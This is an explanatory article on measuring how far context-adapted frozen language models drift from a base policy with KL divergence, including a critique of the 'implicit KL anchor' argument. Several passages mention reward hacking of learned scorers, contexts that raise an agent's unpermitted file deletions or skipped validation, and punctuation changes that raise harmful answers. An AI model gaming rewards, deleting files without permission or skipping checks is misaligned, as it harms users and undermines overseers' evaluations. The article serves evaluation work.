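# Whether Language Models Adapted Through Prompts and Context Stay Close to the Base Model

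## Changing behaviour without changing weights, and the claim that the model stays close

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. Its developers shape its behaviour by training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. After training ends, users can still change what the model does by changing the text it reads. They can add worked examples, rewrite the instructions, supply notes on earlier attempts, or divide a job among several copies that pass text to one another. A model adapted this way, with its weights unchanged, is called a frozen model.

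Adapting a model through text usually costs far less than retraining it, and it works on commercial models whose weights customers cannot see. Some researchers argue that it also keeps the model's behaviour close to the original because the weights do not change, much as if a penalty held it there. A team that believes this has less reason to retest a system after adapting it, so it matters whether the argument is sound and what "close" means.

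### One set of weights, many policies

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

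The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, history and retrieved notes. A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs or actions for a given input. It is written π_θ(y | x, C), where θ stands for the weights, x for the task, C for the rest of the context and y for the output. Fixing θ determines how the model turns text into probabilities, but the probabilities still depend on x and C.

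Suppose a shop uses a model to decide refund requests. Under a one-line instruction, the model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time. The shop then adds its last twenty decisions to the context, most of them generous, and the model approves the same request half the time. The base policy is the model's behaviour under the one-line instruction, and the adapted policy is its behaviour with the twenty decisions added. A base policy is always defined for a stated starting context, because the model's "original behaviour" depends on what that context contains.

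Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some prompting choices, including formatting, can reduce a model's performance from 60% to near zero. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) adapts an agent, meaning a model that acts in several steps with tools, by changing only its context. The agent is frozen, and a separate small program learns which of 729 possible contexts to pick for each task. Each context combines six settings: prompt style, tool use, memory, planning, verification and a limit on steps. The program's objective rewards success on the task and penalizes token use and delay, among other things, but it has no term for distance from any base policy.

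### Three ways to change the context

The oldest way to change a model's behaviour through its context is to include examples. This is called in-context learning, and it requires no weight update. It became common around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. In in-context reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own past attempts, good and bad, each shown with its score. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) defines the context for attempt number t as containing a text version of every earlier attempt and its reward, so the policy changes from one attempt to the next while the weights θ stay fixed. Raw attempts take up a lot of space, so some systems instead keep an experience library, a store of short written lessons from past attempts that is added to later contexts. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), the model writes such lessons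 by comparing better and worse answers to the same question.

In prompt evolution, a program, often a language model itself, proposes rewrites of an instruction, runs the task with each version, keeps the one that scores best, and repeats the process from there. *Experience as a Compass* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) applies this to HERA, a system in which several agents with different roles answer questions from Wikipedia. When an agent causes a failure, HERA drafts variants of that agent's prompt, some asking for more thoroughness and some for more caution, and replays the whole task with each. It then extracts specific rules that fix the recent error and broader principles meant to last, and adds both to the prompt. Finally, it trims the prompt to a length limit and removes contradictions.

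Orchestration is deciding which model calls or agents run, in what order, and what input each one gets. In HERA, a frozen model acts as the orchestrator and chooses among agents that break up questions, retrieve passages, select evidence and write answers. To compare the home countries of two films, it can run two retrieval steps in parallel and pass both results to an agent that compares them. Each call has its own context, and one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. The system as a whole therefore has a policy too, which can change when the order of calls changes, even if every prompt stays the same.

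### KL divergence and the penalty built on it

To say how far an adapted policy is from a base policy, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are equal.

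In the refund case, the base policy Q refuses with probability 0.9 and approves with probability 0.1, while the adapted policy P gives each a probability of 0.5. The refuse term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), about −0.29, and the approve term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.80, so the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37 nats. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order, so anyone who reports a figure has to say which policy came first. The divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to an output outside Q's support, which is the set of outputs to which Q gives more than zero probability, because the formula then divides by zero.

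Reinforcement learning (RL) is where the divergence became a penalty. In RL, a language model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most trainers do not maximise the reward alone. They maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is usually a saved copy of the model from before this stage of training, and the trainers choose the value of β. If β is zero, the objective does not depend on the earlier model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to optimal control theory in the 2000s and its use on language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. According to Lambert, most implementations of RL from human feedback still used this kind of penalty in 2026.

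The penalty limits how far training moves the model toward higher reward, but it has little effect when β is small enough. Suppose the refund shop's scorer is faulty and gives one point for every approval and nothing for a refusal. Without a penalty, the best policy approves everything. Lambert derives the best policy with the penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 1, the trained model approves the borderline request 23% of the time, up from 10%, and has moved 0.07 nats from the reference. At β = 0.25, it approves the request 86% of the time and has moved about 1.6 nats.

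Trainers accept this penalty because their scorers are imperfect. The scorer is often another model, trained on human judgements, and an optimiser can find text that scores highly but that no person would like. Lambert mentions repeated rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the scorer, and long, confident answers that help no one. Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2019 that trainers keep the new policy near a copy of the initial model, which was already highly capable, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that a scorer is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the model writing that sort of text. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives fluency and more stable results as further reasons.

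Putting the trained policy first in the divergence suits the purpose, because the penalty is then large when the model starts to favour outputs that were unlikely under the reference policy. This direction also makes the divergence easy to estimate during training. The training program samples answers from the current model, computes the log-probability of each under both models, averages the difference, and subtracts the resulting penalty from the reward.

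### The claim that a frozen model stays close

The Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent set out to imitate an RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), without training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, scores them against one another, and updates the weights under a KL penalty. The Tencent method keeps the group comparison but edits an experience library instead of updating the weights. These edits are meant to change the model's behaviour, and the team writes that the model with its updated library "produces a shifted output distribution". The method has no KL penalty to limit this shift, but the team suggests that the frozen model limits it by acting as a strong prior, with "built-in stability analogous to the KL-divergence constraint" in GRPO.

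Li and Ramakrishnan took up the idea six months later. HERA's orchestrator borrows from GRPO, and their paper cites the Tencent version. The idea began as an analogy, but they claim outright that the adapted policy "remains close to the original model distribution" because updates come through the context and leave the parameters unchanged. They make a similar claim about evolved prompts. In an appendix, they call the frozen model an "implicit KL anchor" that keeps the new policy within the support of the old one, and they give a short derivation to back this up. The main experiments in the two papers measure other things, chiefly accuracy, tool calls, token use and the pattern of calls between agents.

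An adapted system can have a real KL penalty without training. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights. Its objective is the expected advantage of an action (how much better it is than the average action) minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the frozen policy. The solution has the same exponential form as in the refund example. The method applies it by adding a bonus to each action's logit in proportion to the action's estimated advantage, and the designer chooses the scale of the bonus. The Tencent system and HERA have no such setting, so any limit on how far their behaviour moves has to come from the way the model responds to text.

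### Three questions inside the claim

"The model stays close" can answer three different questions, and a reader judging a real system needs to distinguish them.

Comparing the weight files before and after adaptation shows whether the weights have changed, but unchanged weights do not necessarily mean unchanged behaviour. *CFA* (2026), a method for RL on models that handle both images and text, is based on the finding that forgetting (the loss of earlier skills) tracks how much a model's outputs change, not how far its weights move. The method therefore lets the weights move and penalises differences in output probabilities on a fixed set of inputs. *CFA* studied training, where weights do change, so its result does not show how far a frozen model's outputs move from the base model's, but it is a reason to measure outputs directly.

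Staying close can mean that the output probabilities remain near the old ones. A KL penalty controls this kind of closeness in training, and it is the kind Li and Ramakrishnan assert. To measure it, we need two named contexts, a set of inputs and a direction for the divergence. In the refund case, the figure of 0.51 nats is for one request under two particular contexts, and another request could give a very different number.

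A model can stay close to its base model overall and still change in the conduct people care about, such as whether an agent deletes files without asking, refuses a dangerous request, or pays a refund it should not. Suppose a new context raises the rate at which an agent deletes a file without permission from once in a thousand runs to once in a hundred. If those are the only two outcomes, the KL divergence of the adapted policy from the base policy is 0.014 nats, which looks negligible beside the refund example. An instruction to answer in French changes nearly every token but may leave every decision as it was. Some evidence suggests that the overall distance can still be informative. Lambert reports experiments in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on new tasks and found that the KL divergence from the initial policy, measured on the new task alone, closely predicted the loss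 of old skills (R² = 0.96). However, all of those models were adapted by weight updates, and the loss of a skill is only one of the changes in conduct that an operator might worry about.

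## Choosing the baseline and measuring the distance from it

Researchers need to choose the baseline, the inputs and the distance measure before measuring how far a model has moved, because changing any one of them can change the result from a small shift to a large one.

### The baseline

Suppose the refund shop's model, with no instructions, approves the borderline request half the time. The one-line instruction lowers approvals to 10%, and adding the twenty generous decisions raises them back to 50%. It is then correct to say that the adapted policy has moved 0.51 nats on this decision from the one-line instruction, and also that it has not moved from the empty prompt.

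An operator can choose among three baselines. The first is the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers change its weights by training it further into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests, so a comparison with the pretrained model mixes the effects of that training with those of the operator's context. The second is the assistant with an empty prompt, and any difference from it comes from text the operator added. The third is the assistant with its first system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of every conversation). Somebody has usually tested and approved that version, so it is the natural baseline for deciding whether to test again.

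Results for the pretrained model may not carry over to the assistant. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started a model's answers to mathematics problems with two fixed tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then the word "Okay", and let the model write the rest. The accuracy of the pretrained version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, rose from 42% to 78%. With a nearly identical opening, the accuracy of the Instruct version, an assistant built on the same model, rose only from 92.1% to 93.7%.

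A system can also be designed to be close to one baseline and far from another. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) trained a model to behave without a prompt as the original model did with one, using the KL divergence between the two policies as the loss. After they baked in an instruction to be always sad, the unprompted model listed gloomy words where the original had listed cheerful ones. Across several such instructions, the baked models performed within 8% of the prompted originals on held-out questions. The baked model is therefore close to the prompted baseline and far from the unprompted one. The original model with the sad prompt in its context is just as far from the unprompted baseline, although its weights have not changed.

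### The inputs

To describe a whole system, evaluators average the KL divergence over a set of inputs:

D = average over x of KL(π_θ(· | x, C_new) ‖ π_θ(· | x, C_start)).

A large D on the adapted task may only mean that the adaptation worked. Measuring D on unrelated tasks can reveal side effects. Safety-relevant probes, such as dangerous requests or chances to act without permission, test behavior that ordinary inputs seldom bring out.

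Adaptation can affect a model's refusals much more than its accuracy on other tasks. When Bhargava and colleagues baked the worked examples for one benchmark into a model, its accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by at most 3.4%. Wang and colleagues tried the opening they had selected on mathematics on 200 unsafe requests, and the pretrained Olmo model gave harmful content in 0.2% of its answers. Changing only the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" raised that figure to 42.4%. Testing the openings on mathematics alone would not have revealed this difference.

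### From tokens to whole answers

Researchers report KL divergence per token or per answer, and the two can differ by a factor of hundreds. The chain rule connects them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state it in a form equivalent to

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over positions t of the average of KL(P(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁)),

where the average runs over texts that P writes. At each position, both policies read the same answer so far, and the formula compares their probabilities for the next token. The sum over positions is the divergence for the whole answer.

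If the divergence averages 0.02 nats per token and answers run to 500 tokens, the divergence per answer is 10 nats. A typical answer from the adapted policy is then about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the base policy. A report that gives only the per-token figure makes the system look almost unchanged. Per-answer figures can also mislead, because they grow with length. A context that makes answers twice as long doubles the total even if the divergence per token stays the same.

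The direction of the divergence matters most when a behaviour is new. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) models a policy that follows the base policy most of the time and does something new with probability ε. KL(base ‖ adapted) is then at most about ε, however strange the new behaviour is, because text from the base policy almost never contains it. KL(adapted ‖ base) averages over the adapted policy's text, which contains the new behaviour. If the base policy performs an act once in a million runs and the adapted policy performs it once in a hundred, then, counting only whether the act occurs, KL(base ‖ adapted) is 0.010 nats and KL(adapted ‖ base) is 0.082 nats.

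The pattern reverses when adaptation removes behaviours. In an example from the same paper, the base policy has two distinct kinds of output and the new policy keeps one. KL(adapted ‖ base) is only 0.689, close to ln 2, the divergence that results from always choosing one of two equally likely options. KL(base ‖ adapted) is 8.31. An evaluator who worries about new conduct should use KL(adapted ‖ base), and one who worries about lost skills or variety should also compute KL(base ‖ adapted). Papers use the labels "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. *Multi-Reward Hacking* calls KL(base ‖ adapted) the forward direction, while Wang and colleagues use "forward" for the divergence with the newly trained policy first.

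### Estimating the divergence from samples

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so evaluators estimate the distance from a sample of answers, much as training programs do for the KL penalty. With a frozen model, they generate answers under the new context, then score them with the same model under both contexts. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues used this method to compare pairs of prompts on one model, Vicuna-7B.

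The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and with few samples it can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. A popular remedy, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, adds a correction term to each sample that keeps the estimate from going below zero. Amini and colleagues show that the variance of this version can be unbounded. They recommend keeping the sampled answers but computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. This estimate is never negative, and its variance is no higher than that of plain sampling.

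They tested the methods by measuring the divergence between GPT-2, a small older model, and a version of it trained to write positive film reviews. The divergence was 6.76. With one sampled answer per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the exact-per-token version 0.11. Schulman's version had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged 6.28, an error they attribute to numerical instability. An evaluator with access to all the token probabilities has little reason to use a method other than the exact-per-token one.

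The direction of the KL divergence determines which model's text to score. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes KL(base ‖ trained) on text from the base model and KL(trained ‖ base) on text from the trained one. It also reports separate averages for names and other entities that a check found accurate and for those it did not find accurate. An operator could likewise report separate averages for tool calls and ordinary prose.

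Some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two and then averages the results. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare a model's first answer token under a prompt that gives the user's identity and under a neutral one. The measure is symmetric, never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), and stays stable even when, for example, a film title is likely under one prompt and nearly impossible under the other. In the high-divergence cases inspected in the paper, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of at least 33,000 accounted for over 90% of the divergence. These tokens were the beginnings of content words tied to the identity, so an evaluator can list the top contributors to see what changed as well as how much. Because the measure is bounded, however, it cannot show two policies moving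 further apart once they hardly overlap.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial interfaces return only sampled text, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out. Others show probabilities for the few most likely tokens. When these probabilities are available, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends the same prompt many times to two interfaces, asks for one token each time, and compares the average log-probabilities. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method fills in the lowest value on that list. It then shuffles the samples between the two groups to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. An operator could run the same test on one interface under two contexts.

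Evaluators who have only the text of the answers, without probabilities, can compare two collections of answers directly. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Gao and colleagues that measures how similar the strings are within each collection and between the two. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead draws one answer from the API for each prompt and checks where it ranks among many answers from a local copy of the reference model. This method can detect an altered prompt as well as a replaced model, but customers of a closed model do not have the local copy it requires.

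These tests mainly detect whether two policies differ. With enough samples they will flag even a trivial difference, so a positive result does not show that the model has moved far. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* suggests a method that comes closer to measuring content. It represents the meaning of each answer numerically and checks whether answers lean toward one of two competing framings of a topic.

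The most direct substitute is to count how often the model refuses, calls a particular tool, or takes one side when asked for an opinion. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) does this for pronouns. It estimates how often a model chooses the feminine pronoun in a sentence with and without extra context, computes the two-outcome KL divergence for each sentence as in the refund case, and averages over sentences. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is easier to explain to an operator. It is 0.4 for the refund policies because approvals rose by 40 percentage points.

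Counts also give a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions, because merging outcomes into categories can never increase the KL divergence. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) lists this property among the reasons for using KL divergence. If counting only refusals and approvals gives a divergence of 0.51 nats, the divergence over complete answers is at least 0.51 nats, and it could be far larger because the wording may have changed too.

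### Small distances with serious changes, and large ones without

The same property limits how much the probability of a single act can change. If the base policy performs an act with probability b and the adapted policy with probability a, then a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] cannot exceed KL(adapted ‖ base) over complete answers. A KL of 0.02 nats per answer therefore allows a one-in-a-thousand act to rise to about 1.2%, roughly twelve times its old rate. But an average of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 10 nats per answer. At that total the limit is almost useless, because making a one-in-ten-thousand act certain takes only 9.2 nats.

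Averaging over inputs hides even more. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's tasks is to tidy a shared folder. Under the starting context the agent deletes files without asking in 1% of those tasks, and under the new context in 90%. Nothing else changes. The KL divergence on the folder tasks is 3.8 nats, but the average over all tasks is 0.019 nats per answer. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. The average therefore shows only that the overall rate of deletions changed by less than ten percentage points, although the rate on folder tasks rose by 89 points.

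Suppose instead that the new context makes every answer begin with a heading that the base policy would have written once in 20,000 answers. The model then continues as the base policy would have after that heading, and every decision stays the same. The divergence is 9.9 nats per answer, about 500 times the figure for the deleted files.

Rewording a real prompt can easily produce a large divergence, even when the meaning barely changes. Melamed and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred answers to a prompt and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", its guess was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", and the divergence between the two on Vicuna-7B was 16.3. Divergences for the five pairs they listed ranged from 12.9 to 19.4. Some guesses dropped a detail, such as a request for exactly two methods, but most meant nearly the same thing as the original. The team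 then used an optimiser to search for strings of tokens that would reproduce the original answers. The resulting strings were gibberish, yet their divergences from the same original prompts were only 1.6 to 4.4. An operator comparing two prompts by reading them may therefore misjudge which will move the model further.

KL divergence still carries some information about rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes six adapters (small sets of added weights) for one base model and varies how strongly each is amplified. The six failure-rate curves differ when plotted against amplification strength but roughly line up when plotted against KL divergence. The paper uses the divergence to choose where to measure, but warns that it "does not certify the extrapolation" to the rare-failure rate. None of these distances indicates whether a change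 is welcome, as *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) says of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Besides the distance, an operator needs the rate of each serious act on inputs where that act is possible.

### A yardstick from other models

A KL divergence in nats is hard to interpret without reference values. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide some in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They computed the log-probabilities of 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, under many open models, and used the differences to estimate the KL divergence between pairs of models. Because models split text into tokens differently, they divided by passage length in bytes and reported the results in bits per byte.

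| Comparison | Median (bits per byte) | Mean (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Successive saved versions late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Same design, different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pair across all types | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The median divergence between a fine-tuned model and its parent is smaller than that between two models of the same type, and much smaller than that between two models picked at random. The means are far higher than the medians in the last four rows, so some pairs are much further apart than is typical. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, is meant to leave behaviour unchanged, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Their medians are almost the same, so the size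 of the divergence does not distinguish the two.

The study's main limitation is that it scores fixed text that none of the models wrote. The probability a model gives to an old web page and the answers it gives users can each change with little or no effect on the other. For passages averaging 972 bytes, 0.40 bits per byte comes to about 270 nats per passage. The GPT-2 model that learned to write positive reviews was 6.76 nats per review from its parent, measured on its own text. These two fine-tuning results differ in models, training, length and the text scored, so they are not comparable even in the same unit. Kishino and colleagues found that a second random sample from the Pile gave nearly the same distances (a correlation of 0.99), but they did not test other kinds of text.

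A follow-up by Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, comes closer to the case of a frozen model by scoring fixed responses to given prompts. It estimates the KL divergence between two policies as half the variance of the difference in their log-probabilities, an approximation that holds when both are close to the source of the responses. The resulting ranking of distances agreed well with estimates from the models' own answers across eight models (a rank correlation of 0.94) and somewhat less well across 24 models (0.83).

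The same method can place one model under several prompts on a common map. The team tested 552 models, adding "Let's think step by step" to each prompt, repeating the prompt, or doing both. Each edit shifted the models systematically, and the shift from both together was close to the sum of the separate shifts, with a median relative error of 6%. The team tested only these mild edits. An operator with an open model could still use the method to compare a context change with a few changes whose effects are already familiar, by scoring the same prompts and responses under the old context, the new context, and each of the familiar changes.

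### Where in an answer the difference lies

An average over tokens also doesn't show where in the text the policies differ. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning on math problems. At each position, they gave both versions the same preceding text and computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions in both directions. The divergence peaked within the first two tokens of the answer and stayed small afterwards, whether the text came from the pretrained model or the one trained with reinforcement learning.

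Training had mostly changed how answers began. The probability of Olmo's two-token opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. If we count only whether an answer has that opening, the rise amounts to 0.68 nats, or roughly 0.0001 nats per token over the several thousand tokens of a typical answer. When the pretrained model continued from the trained model's openings, it reached the trained model's accuracy. The two models made largely similar predictions about what comes next after any given text, but their later text differed greatly because their answers started differently.

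*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning barely changes a model's predictions at most token positions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models was near zero at over 80% of positions, and in some cases over 98%, despite large differences in performance. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, changed predictions at many more positions.

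Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, and they caution that the longer training of commercial assistants may add abilities that an opening cannot bring out. None of the openings they tried worked on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Both papers compare models with different weights, so neither establishes where the divergence occurs when the weights stay fixed and the context changes. A new instruction might mainly affect the first few tokens, or it might affect every tool call or the whole answer. To find out, an evaluator can plot the divergence by position before averaging it, showing the opening tokens and the tool calls separately.

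## Checking the argument that fixed weights keep a model close

Li and Ramakrishnan support their claim with a short derivation in an appendix to the HERA paper. It concerns how the orchestrator chooses a plan Γ (which agents to run and how to connect them) for a question q. They use the same formula for the agents' evolved prompts. Nothing in the formula is specific to HERA, so the derivation, if it worked, would apply to any frozen model given a new context.

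### The derivation step by step

HERA changes the orchestrator by changing the experience library in its context. Li and Ramakrishnan write the resulting policy as

π_new(Γ | q) ∝ π_base(Γ | q) × exp(f(Γ, q)),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". They define f as the "log-ratio bias introduced by the experience library". Plans with a high f become more likely, and plans with a low f less likely. The appendix does not name the starting context for π_base, but HERA begins with an empty library, so that is the natural choice.

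They then write down an optimisation problem like the one in RL with a KL penalty, with f in place of the reward:

maximise over π: average of f under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The solution is π*(Γ | q) ∝ π_base(Γ | q) × exp(f(Γ, q)/β). At β = 1 this is the formula they started from, and they call the two formulas "structurally equivalent".

Because of this match, they call the frozen model an implicit KL anchor and say it keeps the policy from collapsing or leaving the original model's support. They add that policy gradient methods, the RL algorithms that adjust weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, lack this stability without a constraint.

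The formulas are correct when the two policies have the same support, but because of how the penalised problem is solved, the conclusion does not follow from them.

### Solving the penalised problem

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the scorer is perfect. They call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

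With a penalty, the trainer maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where r is the reward and π₀ the reference policy. To find the maximum, define a candidate

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses essentially this proof for agents built on black-box models. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

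Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given evidence. The reference policy is the prior (the belief before the evidence), exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior (the belief afterwards).

On this reading, HERA's argument has some appeal because the frozen model resembles a prior and the lessons in the library resemble evidence. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* also calls the frozen model a prior. But a posterior can be very far from its prior if the evidence is strong enough. In RL, the trainer sets the strength of the evidence through β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that the solution stays close to the reference policy as β becomes large. With a small β, the same formula allows a large shift, as in the refund shop.

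### The formula fits any pair of policies

In RL, the trainer chooses the reward and β first, and these determine the policy. HERA's derivation reverses this order. The library changes the policy, and f is then the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy and the old one, up to a constant. Such an f exists for any two policies with the same support, so the formula holds whether the new policy is close to the old one or far from it.

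Suppose that, 99% of the time, an orchestrator with an empty library picks a plan that validates the retrieved evidence, and otherwise picks one that skips validation. After some weeks of lessons about saving tokens, it picks the plan with validation only 1% of the time. Then f is ln(0.01/0.99), about −4.6, for the plan with validation, and ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, for the plan without it, a difference of about 9.2. Multiplying the old probabilities by exp(f) gives the new ones, so the case fits HERA's formula exactly. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.98 × 4.6, or about 4.5 nats, nearly nine times the shift in the refund shop.

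The penalised problem does not restrain this policy either. At β = 1, the penalty for moving 4.5 nats is 4.5. The average of f under the new policy is also 4.5, because f is the log-ratio and the KL divergence is its average. The "reward" in HERA's objective therefore cancels the penalty exactly, no matter how far the policy has moved.

The same algebra applies to models with changed weights. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the solution so that the reward equals β times the log-ratio of the trained and reference policies, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. They use this to train a model on human choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. By the same rearrangement, any retrained model that shares its reference policy's support is the best policy for some reward. If HERA's formula proved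 that a model stays close to its base, it would prove the same for all those retrained models, however much training had changed them. Rafailov and colleagues treat β as controlling how far a model moves from its reference policy. In a test on film reviews, they varied β from 0.05 to 5 and measured the KL divergence from the reference policy during training.

More charitably, f could be read as something fixed in advance, such as the F1 score HERA gives each attempt, which measures how well the answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The derivation would then imply a real limit on the shift, but only if a model that reads lessons about past scores reweights its plans in proportion to the exponential of those scores. Li and Ramakrishnan do not test this empirical assumption, and elsewhere in the appendix they describe the score as a "heuristic surrogate".

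Large shifts also happen in practice. In the tests by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, changing punctuation and spacing made harmful answers from the pretrained Olmo model much more common without changing its weights. This moved the policy by about 2 nats, measured only by whether an answer was harmful.

### What would limit the shift

A limit on f would limit the distance. Suppose that, for a given question, the highest and lowest values of f across plans differ by at most B. The rescaling constant is the average of exp(f) under the base policy, so it is at least as large as the smallest exp(f). No plan's probability can then rise by more than a factor of exp(B). The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is an average of the logarithms of the factors by which the plans' probabilities change, so it is at most B.

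For small B, a result of Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, gives a tighter limit. They consider a family of policies in which the strength t of the reweighting grows from zero, and they prove that the divergence at full strength is

KL(π_new ‖ π_base) = ∫₀¹ t × Var_t(f) dt,

where Var_t(f) is the variance of f under the policy at strength t. A quantity confined to a range of width B has a variance of at most B²/4, so the divergence is at most B²/8.

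In penalised RL, f is the reward divided by β, so trainers who know the range of their reward can calculate B before training. The faulty scorer in the refund shop gives 0 or 1. At β = 1, B is 1 and the limit is 0.125 nats, while the best policy moves 0.07 nats. At β = 0.25, B is 4 and the limit is 2 nats, while the best policy moves 1.6 nats.

Some ways of adapting a frozen model also have a known B. Cohen and colleagues learn one number for each token in the vocabulary and add it to that token's logit at every step. B for each token choice is the range of these numbers, so an operator can calculate it and cap it. The cap has to be tight because the limits on distance from the base model add up over an answer. If the range is 0.5, the limit is 0.03 nats per token, but about 16 nats for an answer of 500 tokens. Cohen and colleagues choose their settings by performance, not by distance.

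They call their method deliberately weak because one fixed list cannot express a conditional instruction such as "approve refunds only for damaged goods". A prompt can express one, but nobody can determine B from a prompt. HERA limits the length of prompts and the number of rules, which keeps the text short but doesn't cap its effect, since even a two-word instruction such as "Skip validation" can have a large effect.

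Lessons can also compound. Reversing the orchestrator's preference takes a 9,801-fold change in the odds. If the lessons act like independent pieces of evidence, twenty lessons that each multiply the odds of skipping validation by 1.6 would be enough. Neither HERA nor the Tencent method fixes B, so any ceiling would have to come from theorems about how strongly a context can affect a model.

### Staying within the support

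Li and Ramakrishnan also conclude that the new policy stays within the support of the old one. This is true of an unmodified softmax, but it rules out no text. The softmax function uses exponentials, which are always positive, so every token has some probability in every context, as Cohen and colleagues note. For example, if a command to delete a customer database is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in ten thousand, the whole command has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ but is still within the support.

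A shared support does not cap the KL divergence from one policy to another either. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the divergence grows without limit as the second policy's probability of doing something the first one does approaches zero. If half of the adapted policy's answers are of a kind that the base policy gives once in a million times, the divergence is at least 6.2 nats. If the base policy gives them once in a trillion times, it is at least 13.1 nats.

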